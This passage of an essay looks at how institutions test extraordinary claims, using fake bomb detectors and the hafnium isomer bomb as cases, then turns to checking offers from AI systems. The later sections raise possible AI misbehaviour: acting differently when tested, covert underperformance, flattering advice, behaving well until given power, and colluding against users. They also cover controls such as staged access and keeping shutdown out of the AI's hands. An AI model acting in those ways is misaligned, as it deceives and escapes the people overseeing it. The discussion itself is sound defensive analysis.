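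A test can also be too strict. A real detector that is right 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of scoring ten out of ten (0.9¹⁰), so a ministry that required a perfect score would reject about two-thirds of such detectors. The Mexican design avoided this by using more trials and a lower pass mark. With 20 searches among eight boxes, a guesser has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right more than half the time. The chance that a detector with 85 per cent accuracy would be wrong more than half the time is also below 1 in 10,000, so an honest inventor should prefer this test to a shorter one.

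Few worthless devices would pass a test like that, which is why the blind test in the earlier Bayes example was much more convincing than the promoter's own demonstration.

### Why the soldiers kept using it

Years of use at checkpoints did not expose the ADE 651 as a fake, because almost every car there is harmless. If one car in 100,000 carries a bomb, a detector that never reacts will be right about the other 99,999. If the aerial swings and a search finds nothing, the guard takes it for an ordinary false alarm.

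*Detecting a Fake*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, gives other explanations. After an explosion, people help the injured and look for the culprit before they ask why a detector missed the bomb. The guards had not chosen the device and did not think checking it was their job. The psychiatrist Raj Persaud adds that admitting it was a fake would have left them with nothing to replace it. Neither he nor the article's other expert had studied the guards, but their explanations are plausible.

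Clear test results did not end the use of fake bomb detectors. In June 2009 an American army laboratory found the ADE 651 useless, and the army warned its own staff in Iraq. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010. In May 2013, the BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* reported that some checkpoints were still using it. Iraq's prime minister did not order police to stop using it until July 2016, after another deadly attack in Baghdad. In Thailand, scientists tested another detector, the GT200, by hiding explosives in one of four boxes. It found them 4 times in 20, fewer than the five expected from guessing. The prime minister told the security forces to stop buying it, but the army chief refused to order soldiers to stop using it.

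Hone accepted that nobody could prove the device had caused a particular death. But he was satisfied that it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries by giving people a false sense of security, and he gave McCormick the maximum sentence of ten years.

An institution should decide before a test who will act on the result. It should also have a replacement ready, such as sniffer dogs, for the people who would lose the device. Otherwise a failed test may stop new orders but leave existing devices in use.

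### The hafnium bomb

Expert review is meant to catch flaws that a sponsor misses, but a sponsor can ignore it. In the early 2000s, American defence agencies funded work on a bomb that would release energy from an unusual form of the metal hafnium, even though leading physicists had told the government that the evidence was very weak.

The nuclei of this form, called an isomer, hold extra energy that they normally release slowly, with half of them decaying in 31 years. In 1999 a team under Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had sped up the release by a few per cent. Collins later told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would equal ten tons of explosive if all the energy could be released at once.

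Peter Zimmerman, then chief scientist of the American arms control agency, asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, to review the experiment. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the group called it "inconclusive, at best" and suggested a decisive one with a much stronger X-ray source. A team at Argonne National Laboratory ran that experiment with a beam about 100,000 times as intense and found no effect. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team removed the aluminium, tried again in 2002 and still found nothing. Collins then said that the new target held too little of the isomer.

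A second review, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded in 2002 that the original paper should not have passed peer review. But at the end of that year DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set up a panel to work out how to make the isomer in large quantities.

One panel member, the physicist William Herrmannsfeldt, begged the chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team as well as Collins. The chairman replied that this would be "too disruptive". Herrmannsfeldt and four of the other 12 members then asked in writing for a quick independent review of the evidence, but had not received one by May 2004.

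In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman admits he thought, rather naively, that the JASON report would end the programme. But JASON could only give advice. DARPA, which had long funded the group, stopped in 2002. That decision may have had nothing to do with hafnium, but it shows that an agency can stop funding the reviewers who criticise it.

Reviewers need some power over the money, such as the right to withhold the next payment until the sponsor has answered their objections in writing. A stubborn panel could use this power to delay a good project, so someone senior to both sides should be able to overrule the panel, in writing and under their own name.

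Congress used that power over hafnium research in 2004, when both armed services committees recommended refusing the $4 million that DARPA wanted for the following year. According to AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*, the House committee was particularly sceptical of research into making the isomer before anyone had shown that X-rays could trigger it.

### Deciding when to stop

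The committee's objection gives a good rule for releasing money in stages, which is to pay first for the cheapest step whose failure would end the project. Triggering could be tested cheaply with micrograms of material, while production would have needed enormously expensive new facilities. DARPA's interest in an unlikely idea was reasonable, since its job is to take long shots and JASON itself had proposed another experiment. Its mistake was planning for production after the triggering experiments had failed.

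Arithmetic could have raised doubts even earlier. Herrmannsfeldt calculated from Collins's own figures that releasing 2.45 units of energy from the hafnium would take about 16 units of X-ray energy. So the isomer would have been useless as a power source even if everything Collins reported was true. A bomb would have needed a chain reaction, which Herrmannsfeldt calculated to be impossible. Calculations like these belong in the first check, when officials write down what the offer predicts and whether that would be worth having.

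The project also lacked a stopping rule. Each time an experiment found nothing, Collins named a new fault in it. He may have been sincere, and his objection about aluminium was reasonable enough that the Argonne team acted on it. But before the first experiment, both sides could have agreed on the target, the X-ray energies, the size of the expected effect and what would happen if it did not appear.

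Organisers of a later experiment tried something close to this by inviting critics to comment on the plans, provided the critics agreed to accept a positive result. Zimmerman doesn't mention supporters promising to accept a negative one. He suggested running the same procedure with ordinary hafnium and letting computers control the experiment, so that the experimenters could not adjust their instruments to favour the isomer. The organisers rejected all his suggestions.

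A project official later wrote that the experiment had been very successful, but in 2007 the results were still unpublished. In 2008 an evaluation by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that no independent group had confirmed any of the reported triggering.

### Does training help?

Training staff to recognise sales tactics costs less than most of these checks, but there isn't much evidence on how well it works. A review in *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus, 2017) describes a field test of a 90-minute workshop for investors. Three days after the workshop, an experienced telemarketer rang the participants and offered to send them information about an oil and gas investment. Eighteen per cent agreed to give their contact details, compared with 36 per cent of people who had signed up for the following week's workshop.

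Halving the rate is a large effect for 90 minutes of training. But three days is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and nobody in the test had to decide whether to hand over money. FINRA's education foundation and AARP, which ran the test, had also designed the workshop. In two other studies, warning calls from a call centre made people at risk of lottery fraud less likely to respond to fraudulent pitches. According to the review, this result may not carry over to investment fraud.

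Even if the effect of training lasted, it would protect an institution less than it protects each official, because a promoter needs only one sponsor. If a promoter approaches five officials who respond independently at the rates in the workshop test, the chance that at least one agrees to hear more falls from 89 per cent without training to 63 per cent with it. Training is probably most useful if it teaches officials to send every tempting offer to someone else for testing.

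### AI results that anyone can check

How well these checks work on an offer from an AI system, or from the company that built it, depends on what the offer promises. The safest results are those a buyer can verify without trusting whoever produced them.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. No one could read that much with care, but the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The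 communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

Anthropic's commercial interest in the result didn't matter, because outsiders could run the check themselves. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, did so and confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anyone who relies on a Lean check still has to trust the checking program and confirm that it checked the statement they care about, but confirming the statement is much less work than reading the proof.

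Very few offers of outsized power consist of a theorem. A company could prove that missile defence software meets its specification, but the proof would not show that the specification describes real missiles correctly. And if an AI finds a correct proof, that is no evidence that the AI would be safe with more authority.

### Testing a copy

A buyer can test many other capabilities by getting a copy of the system and running it on its own computers. If a company says its AI can find dangerous flaws in software, the buyer could plant 50 flaws in programs the company has never seen, mix in some sound programs, and count how many flaws the system finds and how many sound programs it wrongly flags. Without the sound programs, a system that flagged every program would appear to pass the test.

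Testing a copy also rules out hidden human workers, whom the shopping app Nate allegedly used to fill in its orders. It lets the ministry repeat the test and confirm that the version it will use is the one it tested.

Rare failures are much harder to find. A system that fails once in 200 uses has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. If the ministry then used it 10,000 times a day, it would fail about 50 of those times. An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so the tasks should look as much like ordinary work as possible. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported a gap in GPT-6 Astra's scores that shows how much the framing of a task can matter.

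Officials can also run a blind test of an AI's advice. The GT200 operators found what they already knew was there, and an AI that tries to please its users may likewise recommend what the minister seems to want. Staff could put the same question to two fresh copies of the system, hinting to one that the minister favours a project and to the other that the minister opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the hint, it is weak evidence about the project's merits. The test takes a few minutes, but it won't detect an AI that gives everyone the same misleading advice.

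### What nobody can fully test in advance

A strategy for defeating a rival depends on how the rival responds. Officials can test it in a war game, but the players can only guess what the real opponent would do. Officials learn more by first taking steps they can reverse and seeing how the rival reacts.

Forecasts are easier to score, but often only after the institution has had to decide. If an AI predicts that a weapon will give a country a decisive advantage in ten years, officials can ask what should happen within six months if the prediction is right. A good record on six-month predictions is some evidence of skill, but it is weak evidence that the AI can predict events unlike any in that record.

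A promise of loyalty is the hardest to check, because it matters most once the AI has enough power to break it without consequences. Giving the AI that power as a test would be dangerous, and the AI may recognize a simulated test. Researchers may eventually learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. Until they can do so reliably, an institution should make sure it doesn't have to depend on the promise.

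### Stages, second opinions and sign-off

Granting access in stages limits how much an institution can lose at each step. This works well for money and computing time, which the institution can cut off, but poorly for secrets, which nobody can take back once the system or its developer has copied them. The institution should therefore start with the access it can most easily withdraw. It should never grant anything that would stop it from withdrawing the rest, such as control over the shutdown procedure.

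Testing in stages can still fail in two ways. A misaligned AI might behave well until the last stage, in which case its good record would give no evidence of the misalignment. The ministry may also come to depend on the system, so that by the fourth stage switching it off would halt supplies to the army. The ministry would then have a right to withdraw access that it could not use in practice, unless staff had regularly practised working without the system.

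A second opinion should come from a model built by another company, working from the original data rather than the first model's summary. The second model may still share the first one's blind spots, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Officials can check for this by planting known errors in a plan and counting how many the second model finds. If it finds only six of 20, its approval of the real plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound. This test can't show whether the two models would cooperate against the people who use them.

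Human sign-off requires a person to approve an AI's proposal before it is carried out, but that person needs time and independent information to judge it. An official who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the only explanation of a request comes from the AI, the signature does little more than identify someone to blame. Sign-off works better when it is reserved for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing classified data, and when a second person with no stake in the project must also approve. This is slower, and in a real emergency the delay could do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

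### The cost of refusing true offers

All of these checks will sometimes delay or reject a genuine offer. Suppose an AI designs a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a month if it worked, and a proper trial takes six months. If the treatment has an even chance of working, waiting for the trial means losing 3,000 lives on average. If the chance is 1 per cent, the average loss is 60, and an untested treatment may well kill more people than that. It is therefore often worth running a quick, rough test first, because it shows whether to rush the longer one.

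Officials can also refuse an offer without testing it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi asked the US Navy to pay for research into uranium explosives. Zimmerman recalls that a naval officer named Hooper dismissed him after a brief meeting. The early experiments cost only a few thousand dollars, so the Navy could have paid for one without believing a bomb would work.

Refusing a device that works rarely ends an official's career, because nobody sees what it would have done. Buying a useless detector is riskier for the official because everyone can see it at the checkpoint. Officials who fear embarrassment will therefore refuse too many offers after a scandal.

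An institution can retest a random sample of the offers it turns down to find out whether any of them work. If it refuses 500 a year, retests 25 and finds that one works, it may be missing about 20 real ones a year, though an estimate based on one case is very rough. The institution should also state in each refusal what result would reopen the question. An inventor with a working device could then come back with that result, and officials could look again without first having to admit they were wrong.
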